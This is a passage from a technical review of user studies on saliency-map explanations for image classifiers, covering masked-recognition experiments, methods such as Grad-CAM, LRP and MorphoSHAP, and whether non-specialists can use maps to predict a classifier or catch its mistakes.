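| Single objects: errors, experiment 1 | 3.1% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| Single objects: errors, experiment 2 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Single objects: rating | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes: errors, experiment 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| Indoor scenes: errors, experiment 2 | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Indoor scenes: rating | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
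| Landscapes: errors, experiment 1 | 10.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 17.9% |
| Landscapes: errors, experiment 2 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Landscapes: rating | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Participants made fewer errors with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on single objects, but more on indoor scenes. Both differences were significant in the second experiment, and response times showed the same pattern. Participants took 1,292 milliseconds with XRAI and 976 with Grad-CAM on indoor scenes, compared with 947 and 1,059 on single objects. In the easier first experiment, the two methods did not differ significantly on single objects. Averages alone would not show the reversal, since overall error rates in the second experiment were 12.0% for Grad-CAM and 14.4% for XRAI, which is not a significant difference.

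Müller and colleagues looked through the masks to explain their results. For indoor scenes, XRAI often picked areas with clear edges, such as a chair seat, a table leg or a window, which could belong to either kind of room, whereas Grad-CAM's blobs tended to include the dishes on a dining table. With lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of the building and some of its surroundings but hid the top, which distinguishes the two. These explanations are plausible, but the team found them by inspecting the masks after the experiment. The "single objects" were also all tall, narrow buildings, and Grad-CAM might do better on objects that are recognisable from any part.

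Human gaze masks often consisted of several separate blobs, while human-drawn masks were more compact, yet participants made about the same number of errors with both. Breaking up the visible area seems to do little harm as long as each piece is large enough to contain something recognisable.

Masks that led to more errors mostly got lower ratings, but the differences between masks were clearer in the ratings than in the error rates. For single objects, raters scored XRAI clearly below both kinds of human mask, although its error rate in the second experiment was not significantly higher. One reason for caution is that every participant saw each photograph four times, each time under a different mask. The team balanced the order of the masks, but someone who had recognised a lighthouse under one mask would recognise it more easily under the next, especially since masks of single objects often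 showed nearly the same area.

The choice of method mattered more here than it usually does. *How explainable AI affects human performance* found that factors such as the explanation method had surprisingly little influence in the studies it reviewed. In many studies, people see the whole photograph along with the map and can ignore a bad map, but the participants in Dresden had only the mask.

### Uncovering a picture step by step

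Showing people a fixed 5% of the picture tests a method at only that amount. Other researchers uncover the picture gradually, starting with the pixels the method scores highest, and record when people recognise the object.

In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) showed people parts of 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals. They chose which pixels to show first using one of four explanation methods, applied to a ResNet-50, or at random. About 3,200 workers from Mechanical Turk and Lancers, a similar website, first saw 5% of a picture and chose from several labels or "I don't know". If they were wrong or didn't know, they saw more of the picture. Ten workers judged each combination of picture and method.

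The score for a method is the area under a curve that shows accuracy $a_i$ at each visible share $r_i$:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1})$$

If someone recognises a picture once a quarter of it is visible, accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, and the area under the accuracy curve is about 0.75. Lu and colleagues also tested the classifier on partly hidden pictures, keeping the highest-scoring pixels in one test and removing them in another. A good map should produce a large area in the first test and a small one in the second.

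| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, food | 0.639 | 0.469 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.334 |
| People, animals | 0.752 | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.608 | 0.354 |
| Classifier, food, top pixels kept | 0.669 | 0.340 | 0.265 | 0.316 | 0.136 |
| Classifier, food, top pixels removed | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.140 |

People did best with Grad-CAM on both collections. Lu and colleagues think this is because its coarse grid produces mostly connected regions. People did nearly as well with guided backpropagation on animals but not on food, perhaps because an animal is easier to identify from its outline than a curry is. SmoothGrad was slightly better than the plain gradient on food and slightly worse on animals, so removing speckle from a map did not reliably make its masks easier to recognise.

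When the classifier was tested, Grad-CAM was the best method if its top-ranked pixels were kept but the worst if they were removed, behind even a random ordering. Removing scattered pixels leaves holes all over the picture, which Lu and colleagues compare to adding noise. Noise can confuse a network whether or not the missing pixels mattered. The coarseness of a map can therefore affect automatic tests of faithfulness as well as human judgements.

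When more of the picture appeared after an answer, workers knew that the answer had been wrong and could rule it out next time. This weakness in the design probably raised every method's scores and reduced the differences between them.

Dawoud and colleagues compared finer and coarser maps of 102 pictures from 17 categories. They computed two kinds of map for a ResNet-50. Occlusion slides a black square of 32 by 32 pixels across the picture and records how far the classifier's confidence falls, which gives blocky maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, produces finer ones. It passes the class score back through the network, and each unit $k$ divides its share $R_k$ among the units $j$ that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

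$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$. If unit $k$ has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2.

A third set of maps came from ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts it has learned and produces a 7-by-7 map. The fourth set came from ClickMe, a game in which people had uncovered the parts of a picture they thought would help a network recognise it.

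Seventy-six people registered and completed 3,836 rounds. In each round, a little more of a picture appeared every four seconds, and participants had a minute to type the right category, with as many attempts as they liked. Of the 35 who answered a survey, many had a background in computer science and some knowledge of machine learning, so the group included specialists.

| | Recognised | Average pixels revealed |
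|---|---|---|
| ClickMe (human) | 81% | 3,007 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

ProtoPNet's high recognition rate is hard to interpret because its rounds could reveal up to a sixth of the picture, while those for LRP and Occlusion stopped at 10% unless the human map covered more. The comparison between LRP and Occlusion is fairer, and people recognised more pictures with the finer LRP maps. But when Dawoud and colleagues checked which of the three machine methods needed the fewest pixels for each picture, it was Occlusion for 50 pictures, LRP for 35 and ProtoPNet for 17. A coarse block seems to work very well if it covers an informative part of the object, but badly otherwise.

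LRP's ranking of pixels also correlated only weakly with that of ClickMe's human maps, and the rankings from Occlusion and ProtoPNet often didn't correlate with it. People can evidently recognise the same object from different parts of a picture, so their recognising it doesn't show which parts influenced the classifier.

### Whole shapes instead of patches

Superpixels can split one object into several patches or merge several objects into one. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, try to avoid this by scoring whole shapes. At each brightness level in a picture, their program finds connected areas that are darker or lighter than that level and fills any holes in them. For example, a pale clock face on a dark tower becomes one shape, and a dark numeral on the face becomes a smaller shape inside it.

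The program then greys out different combinations of shapes and records the class score. A shape's importance is its Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players. With $M$ shapes in the set $B$ and $v(C)$ as the score when only the shapes in $C$ are visible, the value of shape $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq B \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(M - |C| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

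Suppose a picture has two shapes, a clock face and a post. The score for "clock" is 0 with neither, 4 with the face alone, 2 with the post alone and 8 with both. The face adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 5. The post adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the full score of 8.

The user study had 43 participants from seven countries and used 150 photographs from ImageNet. Participants needed no particular background. They saw a heatmap next to a masked photograph and chose from four labels and "Not sure". To help non-experts, the labels included a broad category, as in "Schipperke (Dog)". The MorphoSHAP mask showed only the most important shape. For the other methods, the mask showed the highest-scoring pixels, covering the same area as the shape.

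Participants identified 91.7% of the objects with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP. They identified 85.6% with ShapBPT, which scores a hierarchy of image regions, and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, which divides the picture along horizontal and vertical lines. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves recognition, but their test shows only that the four methods were not all equal. The study had 976 trials, about 244 per method. At that size, the two-point difference between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP has a margin of error of roughly five points, so the study gives no reason to think either is better. Decision times didn't differ significantly.

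Equal area doesn't make the comparison entirely neutral. MorphoSHAP always showed one complete shape, while the other methods' explanations were limited to the area of that shape. Grad-CAM still did at least as well as MorphoSHAP.

Participants' preferences were very different. They next saw the full photograph with its label and all four heatmaps, and could choose one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. The paper describes these as shares of trials, but they add up to 99.9%, which would mean that hardly anyone picked two maps or chose PartitionSHAP. They may instead be shares of the votes cast for only some of the methods.

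Even so, the lead over Grad-CAM is large, and it can't be due to better recognition. Participants had instructions to avoid highlights so broad that they became uninformative, which counts against Grad-CAM's blobs. They could also see the object and its label by then, so they could judge how neatly each map fitted the object. MorphoSHAP's shapes follow edges in the photograph, so they are likely to look good in this comparison regardless of which part of the object the classifier used.

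### Faces shown for a thirtieth of a second

A line drawing can convey much of a shape while revealing very little area. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses such drawings to explain a classifier of facial expressions. The classifier detects muscle movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, then uses them to predict the expression. Grad-CAM maps highlight where each movement appears, and a separate program extracts lines from the photograph and emphasises those in the highlighted areas.

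The program then adjusts 24 strokes to reduce this quantity:

$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - 0.1\,\cos(z_s, z_y) + 0.01\,\kappa$$

Here $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ are CLIP's embeddings of the sketch, the line image and the predicted label, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The first two terms make the sketch resemble the face and the label, and the third keeps the strokes smooth. The program drops the label term for the last 30% of the adjustment so that finer details can appear.

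Of 466 people recruited through Prolific, 176 passed a screening test and took part. They saw faces with one of six expressions for 33 to 167 milliseconds, with random lines shown before and after. Each face appeared as a photograph, a Grad-CAM map on its own, a photograph with the unimportant parts masked, a plain outline, a sketch by an older program, or a SketchXplain sketch. Participants then named the expression and up to three muscle movements.

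People did worst with the Grad-CAM map alone, and seeing it for longer didn't help them name the expression. They did better when it was laid over the photograph. At 33 milliseconds, people gave more correct answers with the outline or the SketchXplain sketch than with the photograph, perhaps because a photograph contains too much detail to take in so quickly. With more time, the photograph was best, and SketchXplain helped people recall the muscle movements better than any other display except the photograph.

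This doesn't show that finer maps are better, because the displays differed in more than resolution. The sketches depicted faces, but the heatmaps, shown without photographs, had no eyes or mouth. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants which expression the display conveyed, not what the classifier would predict. The program had adjusted each sketch towards the predicted label, so a sketch for "happy" could look happier than the evidence the classifier used. The researchers describe their sketches as rationalisations that go beyond the original classifier.

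In a smaller study, ten people without clinical training used similar displays to judge whether skin lesions might be melanoma. They had learned to look for asymmetry, ragged borders, varied colours and a large diameter. One participant could not see the true border because the edges of the saliency maps were too blurred, and mistook the grey of a masked photograph for uneven colour in the lesion. Line drawings made borders easier to judge, but one participant thought a lesion might be asymmetrical because a line from the older sketching program cut it in half. Fine detail helps when a task depends on the boundary, provided the lines are drawn accurately.

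### Detail for trained eyes

Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, studied how the granularity and colours of activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, affect the detection of spinal fractures on X-rays. More detailed maps helped more experienced readers of the X-rays in particular, while colours also mattered to less experienced ones. Radiologists can presumably use their knowledge of anatomy to judge whether a small highlighted spot is a plausible place for a fracture, but lay viewers lack that knowledge.

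Granularity in this study meant whether a map showed lower-level or higher-level features, so the more detailed maps also described a different stage of the network's processing. The benefit may have come from the difference in stage rather than the detail itself. By contrast, Cabitza (2026), also in radiology, reports in *Spot the Relevance* that maps from a network's fourth layer were significantly more relevant than maps from its third, although earlier layers generally have finer grids. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), participants found Grad-CAM and LIME about equally relevant and comprehensible, but most preferred Grad-CAM's heatmaps. Finer maps don't seem to be better in every case, even for people with medical knowledge.

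### If the classifier used the background

Dawoud and colleagues reason that if a method communicates a classifier's decision well, it should help people recognise objects about as well as human maps do. This test works only if the classifier relies on parts of the image that people would also find informative. Lu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises aeroplanes by the sky. A faithful mask would then fail the test, while an unfaithful one that showed the wings would pass.

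A mask can do very well in a recognition test without containing any information about the classifier. In the Dresden study, participants made fewer errors overall with masks produced from people's gaze and drawings than with either method that explained the network, even though those people knew nothing about the ResNet-152. Similarly, the photographs in the SketchXplain study were the best display at longer durations, although they do not explain the classifier.

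Poor recognition doesn't prove that a map is bad. Müller and colleagues also gave their masks to the ResNet-152 and gradually enlarged the visible area. With 5% of the picture visible, people found indoor scenes hardest to recognize with XRAI's masks, but XRAI worked best for the network once about a quarter was visible. With more than 30% visible, the network's top five guesses out of 365 categories included the right one in about 90% of cases. People never saw these larger masks, and might have found them easier too.

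Masks that help people recognize an image can also be faithful to the network. When 5% of a single-object photograph was visible, the network's top five categories included the right one for 50% of XRAI masks and 30% of Grad-CAM masks. People also did better with XRAI on these photographs. For landscapes, both people and the network did better with Grad-CAM. But nobody can tell from the human results alone whether a new classifier will behave like this one or like the classifier that learned to look for snow.

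Comparing people and the classifier on the same masks is more informative. If the classifier recognises a wolf from a region where people see only snow, that region is worth examining. Dawoud and colleagues warn that showing only the top 10 to 15% of a picture may hide such accidental cues, so the masks should also vary in size. Cases where people succeed and the classifier fails are harder to interpret. In the harder Dresden experiment, people had an error rate of only 6% with Grad-CAM masks of indoor scenes, while the network's top five predictions never included the right room. The masks may have lacked something the network needed, or the network may have failed because 95% of each picture was black.

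## Can non-specialists use a map to predict a classifier or catch its mistakes?

People can recognise a wolf in a saliency mask without knowing anything about the classifier, so a more direct test is to ask them to predict the classifier's answer or judge whether it is wrong. Saliency maps have improved people's results in some studies, though seldom by much, and in others have made people more willing to accept wrong labels. They tend to help most when the classifier relies on the wrong part of the picture.

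### Sixty-eight studies of performance

The 2024 review *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies from 52 publications, collected in February 2024. To qualify, a study had to use maps computed from a real neural network and measure how well people did a task, for example by their accuracy or speed. It also needed a comparison, such as people without maps, people with other maps, or random guessing. The review left out studies that only asked people which map they preferred or how much they trusted it. These rules also exclude the drawing-style experiment by Zhao and colleagues and the ratings of cat and dog maps. The review set no minimum standard of quality, and only 52.9% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 61.8% used lay participants, and another 16.2% gave no information about their participants.

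In 54.4% of the studies, the task was about the AI, such as guessing which label it would choose or deciding whether it relied on something irrelevant. In 39.7%, the task was about the image, such as naming a bird with the AI's help. The remaining studies included both kinds of task.

Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% reported no effect and 29.8% reported harm. The figures total more than 100% because one study can have different results for different images or measures, and they don't show how large the effects were. Benefits were more common in tasks about the AI, where they appeared mainly on images the AI had got wrong. In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the AI was right. This makes sense because a map that exposes a mistake is useful to someone checking the AI but can mislead someone trying to identify what the image shows.

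The quality or visualisation of the maps changed the results in nine of the 68 studies (13.2%). Most studies never varied either, so the low figure is not evidence that they rarely matter. Only about one study in ten varied map quality, and the review found just two that varied how a map was drawn: Yang and colleagues' comparison of heatmaps and blur displays, and Famiglini and colleagues' X-ray study, whose participants had medical training. There is therefore much more evidence that a map's look affects what people think of it than about whether it affects what they can do with it.

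### Forecasting a network's answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. Participants needed a technical background, but the team didn't control for knowledge of machine learning, so some may have been specialists. The network was a VGG-16 that the team had retrained on everyday photographs, stopping short of the best possible accuracy to see whether people could discover its weaknesses.

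Participants predicted the network's result for 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs and the network's results on them. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to judge, so the maps could only help people who learned something general from the examples and applied it to a new photograph.

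People who saw maps made 60.7% of their forecasts correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct forecast per person over 14 photographs. Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes", who would have been right 71% of the time because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs (six times correctly and four times falsely). Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. This overestimate is consistent with participants projecting their own beliefs onto the network.

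The maps seem to have helped people forecast the network's errors rather than its correct detections. Participants as a whole correctly forecast 79.4% of correct detections, 46.9% of false alarms and 36.7% of misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the people who saw maps. If so, it follows from the totals that people with maps forecast about 46% of the errors and people without maps about 37%, while both groups forecast just under 80% of the correct detections. This would fit the pattern in the review. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support firm conclusions about different kinds of outcome. They didn't fully balance the order of the photographs, and they included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

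The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of these were features that a map can mark, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% without maps. People who saw maps mentioned the background and colours less often. They may have learned about the network from the maps, but they may also have overlooked properties such as contrast or lighting, which a network can depend on but a map can't mark as a region. Maps were particularly unhelpful for animals the network missed. They usually highlighted very little, because a saliency map can't mark evidence the network failed to detect.

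### Accepting or rejecting a label

People who use a classifier usually see its answer and have to decide whether to believe it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay people recruited through Prolific. Participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and said whether the label was right. About half judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the rest judged dog breeds.

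Each participant saw one kind of aid or none. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, and another saw maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small areas of a picture that produce the highest score for the label. A third group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. Instead of a heatmap, a fourth group saw the three training photographs with the predicted label that were most similar to the picture being classified.

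| Aid | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, no heatmap was significantly better than another, and people did better with training photographs than with either Grad-CAM or the heatmap made without the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation maps or training photographs than with no aid. The network had mislabelled about two-thirds of the photographs, half of those because the researchers had altered them to cause mistakes. Rejecting every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on dogs.

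Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs with the usual share of classifier errors. A rule that accepts any label with a high enough confidence score would be right for 80.8% of ImageNet photographs. People who saw only the label and score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, the rule was right for 81.1%, and people who saw the score alone or a heatmap did worse than the rule. Only those who saw training photographs did better, at 82.9%.

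Heatmaps may help people judge labels for familiar things when most of the labels are right. But the heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier also beat the simple rule on ImageNet by at least six points, so people didn't necessarily learn anything about the classifier from the other heatmaps. Marking the main object may simply have made people look at it more closely.

Grad-CAM often marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the map gave no sign of the mistake. The mistake was visible from the training photographs, which show that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. For dogs, a heatmap tends to mark a large part of the body, which doesn't help someone tell similar breeds apart.

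The study can't show how visual noise affects these decisions because Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradient maps and two other kinds of detailed map after a pilot, judging them too noisy to be useful.

In the age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues, distorted maps did not significantly change people's errors, even for faces whose age the network had badly misjudged, where people had most reason to be suspicious. For another group, the researchers left out the maps and introduced the network as "Pat", a fallible teammate with a cartoon face. That group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the network's real maps.

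Maps shown without the network's estimate had a small effect that was not significant. But the researchers went through 200 maps by hand, counted which parts of the face were red, and told another group to look mainly at the area around the eyes and at lines on the face. With this guide and no estimate, people's guesses improved by about 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the estimate. The maps evidently contained useful information, but it helped people more when summarized in words than when shown as a separate picture for each face.

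### Choosing between four maps

Someone who sees a picture of a cat labelled "cat" can accept the label without looking at the map. Kim, Meister and colleagues hid the labels to prevent this in *HIVE*, a set of 19 experiments from 2022. Each experiment had 50 people from Mechanical Turk, 950 in all. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

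In one task, participants saw a photograph with a single map and judged whether the network's prediction was right. In another, they saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose both the map for the true class and the map for the class they thought the network had predicted. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM maps. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with one map and 25% with four.

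| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One map, believed the prediction: birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| One map, believed the prediction: ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Four maps, found the true class: birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Four maps, found the true class: ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Four maps, found the network's choice: birds | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Four maps, found the network's choice: ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |

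With a single map, people believed most predictions, right or wrong. On ImageNet they were about 16 points more likely to believe a correct prediction than an incorrect one, so the maps contained some information about errors. On birds the difference was only five points.

The bird results also show that predicting a classifier and catching its mistakes can be very different tasks. When the network was wrong, people still identified its choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as by guessing, but they identified the true species at close to chance. The map for the species the network chose probably looked the most convincing even when that choice was wrong, which would help people predict the network but mislead them about the true species.

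Kim and colleagues did not include a group without maps, because people with neither labels nor maps would have had no basis for an answer. The experiments therefore show what people can learn from the maps alone, but not whether maps improve decisions people could already make from the photograph and the label.

Unfaithful maps might explain such poor results, but they can't explain why people also struggled with BagNet. This network scores small patches of a photograph separately, adds up the scores for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. The heatmap for each class shows the patch scores that make up its total. To find BagNet's choice among four maps, people only had to pick the one with the most red and the least blue. They managed this for 50.4% of the bird photographs BagNet classified correctly, but for only 30.0% of those it got wrong. The heatmaps for BagNet's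 leading candidates apparently looked too similar, even though their totals differed. A number next to each map would have shown the answer, so part of the difficulty came from using colour to show a sum.

Participants still valued explanations. They would have chosen a network without them only if it was, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. After learning their task results, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method from 3.8 to 3.5 (3 is "fair" and 4 is "good"). Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

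### Noticing that a classifier uses the wrong feature

The best-known success is the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which trust in the classifier fell sharply once people saw the maps. Conditions were favourable, because the students knew some machine learning, the classifier had only one cue, and snow at the bottom of a photograph is easy to see and name. Nearly half of the students had suggested snow before they saw any maps, although all of them suggested other patterns too.

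People did much worse in the experiment with captioned pictures, getting the right answer from the maps only 52% of the time. The networks had learned to recognise cabs, cucumbers and zebras from photographs with a word printed on them. The word always matched the picture for one network, while random words had replaced all the correct ones for the other. The researchers called the share of replaced captions "noise". They tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on.

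The 50 workers each saw four pictures at a time with their maps. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and how confident they were in their answers. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings either showed no significant difference between the two or favored the wrong one. Workers were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so their stated confidence would not have identified the wrong answers.

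In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a wider range of defects. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's labels and saliency maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

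Participants gave a sound network a median rating of 4 with plain gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. They gave a network trained on wrong labels medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly based these ratings on its predictions. Someone who sees a beagle labelled "poodle" can reject the network without a map. Participants also relied on the predicted labels when the network's top layer had random weights, or when the photographs showed breeds the network had never learned.

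The maps mattered more for a network that had learned an accidental cue from its training photographs. Most participants said its maps did not highlight what they had expected, and the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the network. Evidently, wrong-looking maps influenced participants less than wrong labels did.

People's median ratings were the same with plain gradient maps as with the smoother SmoothGrad maps, both for the sound network and for the one with the accidental cue. This is one of the few comparisons in which people judged the same networks with more and less speckled maps, and it showed no sign that speckle changed their verdicts. The evidence is weak because the study was small and medians on a five-point scale can hide a fairly large difference.

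In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested whether it helps to know what to look for. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group about possible accidental cues but not the other.

To sort networks into sound and defective, the researchers used a spurious score. For a cue that goes with class $j$, they take images that lack the cue and that the network $f$ doesn't already assign to $j$, and add the cue to each image $x$:

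$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a network estimates children's bone age from X-rays of the hand, and all the training X-rays from before puberty have a hospital tag in the corner. If pasting the tag onto 100 other X-rays changes the answer to "before puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network defective if it scored above 0.85 and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The user study itself was about dog breeds, and participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network.

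| Median rating | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered the median for defective networks from 4 to 3, but the warning didn't lower it further. Only people who had both the warning and concept scores rejected a defective network. Concept scores measure how much a network depends on something a person has named in advance, such as stripes, so people can use them to check a specific cue they suspect.

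The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues counts the SmoothGrad result as a failure because a rating of 3 isn't a rejection. *How explainable AI affects human performance* counts it as a benefit because people became less willing to recommend a biased network. Both readings fit the numbers, since the maps made people more doubtful, which might be enough to prompt a closer inspection but not to stop the network from being sold.

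People also had good reason to hesitate, because a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the network used it. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a visual similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps averaged 0.65 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for a sound network that ignored it. If none of the X-rays on the screen has a tag, no map can highlight one, so a viewer who doesn't already suspect tags may get no clue that the network relies on them. Maps were even less useful when the cue was a blurred background, which has no distinct shape for a map to mark.

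### When the location gives the error away

Non-specialists' success seems to depend largely on whether the location of the highlights is enough to answer the question. Highlighted snow reveals a bad wolf detector because a good one would rely on the animal. But a network that confuses two similar dog breeds may rely on the dog's head both when it identifies the breed correctly and when it doesn't, so an accurate map would highlight the head either way.

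*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2022) supports this explanation well because participants in all three experiments had the same task, predicting which label a classifier would choose. Maps helped when the training data contained a bias and when people had to learn how the classifier told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They didn't help when the classifier confused two similar species of fox, because the maps for its right and wrong answers looked almost identical.

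The age-guessing results fit too. People can find the face in a portrait without help, so a misplaced map does little harm. They struggle to judge how many years to add for a wrinkle, which the map doesn't show. The written guide is a partial exception, since it improved people's guesses by telling them which parts of the face to look at. People may need general guidance on where to look, even if a new map for every face adds little.

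Misplaced highlights can hurt people's performance on search tasks. In a visual quality control experiment described in the review, people did worse with them than with no highlights. The experiment didn't meet the review's inclusion criteria because it used simulated highlights instead of maps from a real network. It still suggests that the age-guessing task was too lenient a test of bad maps, and that its results don't show that distorted maps are harmless.

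In the experiment with captioned pictures, workers had to decide whether a network used the picture or the caption. They did no better than chance, even though the two areas were clearly separate. Asking about location is therefore not enough to make the maps useful. The maps also have to differ visibly between a network that uses the picture and one that uses the caption, and that difference has to reflect which one each network uses.

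More recent evidence is consistent with this. In a 2026 experiment by Bilgiç and colleagues, people found it easier to tell which object a heatmap was about after the researchers removed the part that different phrases shared, probably because the maps for different answers then looked less alike. But participants had to identify the phrase behind a map, which doesn't require finding a mistake.

This could also explain when visual noise and coarse grids matter. A 7-by-7 grid is fine enough to distinguish snow from a wolf but may be too coarse to separate two markings on a fox's face. Speckle could hide a small difference between two maps but leave a large one visible. If so, studies that use only easy differences, or only differences that are impossible to see, will find that the map's look hardly matters. Testing this would require varying noise or resolution separately from the method,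 and also varying how much the right and wrong maps differ. The studies described here didn't do both.

### Does expertise remove the problem?

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM maps were correct in 68.0% of their decisions, compared with 72.6% for lay people, and the six who used training photographs were correct in 76.7%, compared with 76.1%. Five people judging 30 photographs each are too few to show that experts do worse than lay people with Grad-CAM. But there is no sign that knowing how the method works makes its maps much more informative, and even an expert can't tell from a highlight on a bird whether it is a bee-eater or a lorikeet.

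Knowing the pictured objects well doesn't reliably make maps useful either. In the studies covered by *How explainable AI affects human performance*, maps usually did not help physicians classify medical images or specialists find mines in sonar images. In one study, maps improved physicians' diagnoses when a disease was present but also led them to see disease in healthy patients' images.

In interviews from 2022 and 2023 included in the review, professional AI developers found maps useful for forming and testing ideas about what a network relies on. In a realistic bug-finding task, experts used maps more than less experienced people did, but some stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few images. Developers in the 2023 study sometimes found it hard to tell whether a problem affected the whole dataset or what to do about it, and working with maps took effort.

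Experts may have an advantage mainly because they can test what a map suggests. A developer who suspects that the network is relying on a hospital tag can erase the tag from the X-ray, run the network again and see whether its answer changes. Participants in these experiments could only judge from the pictures they were given.

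## Do raters agree with one another, and do ratings agree with other measures?

Researchers usually average people's answers, whether those people rate a saliency map or use it to predict a classifier's output, and treat the average as a property of the map. That average means little if people judge the map differently, but few studies of saliency maps report how closely people agree. Ratings, task results and automatic metrics have often favoured different saliency methods when researchers have compared them.

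### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who answer at random will sometimes give the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

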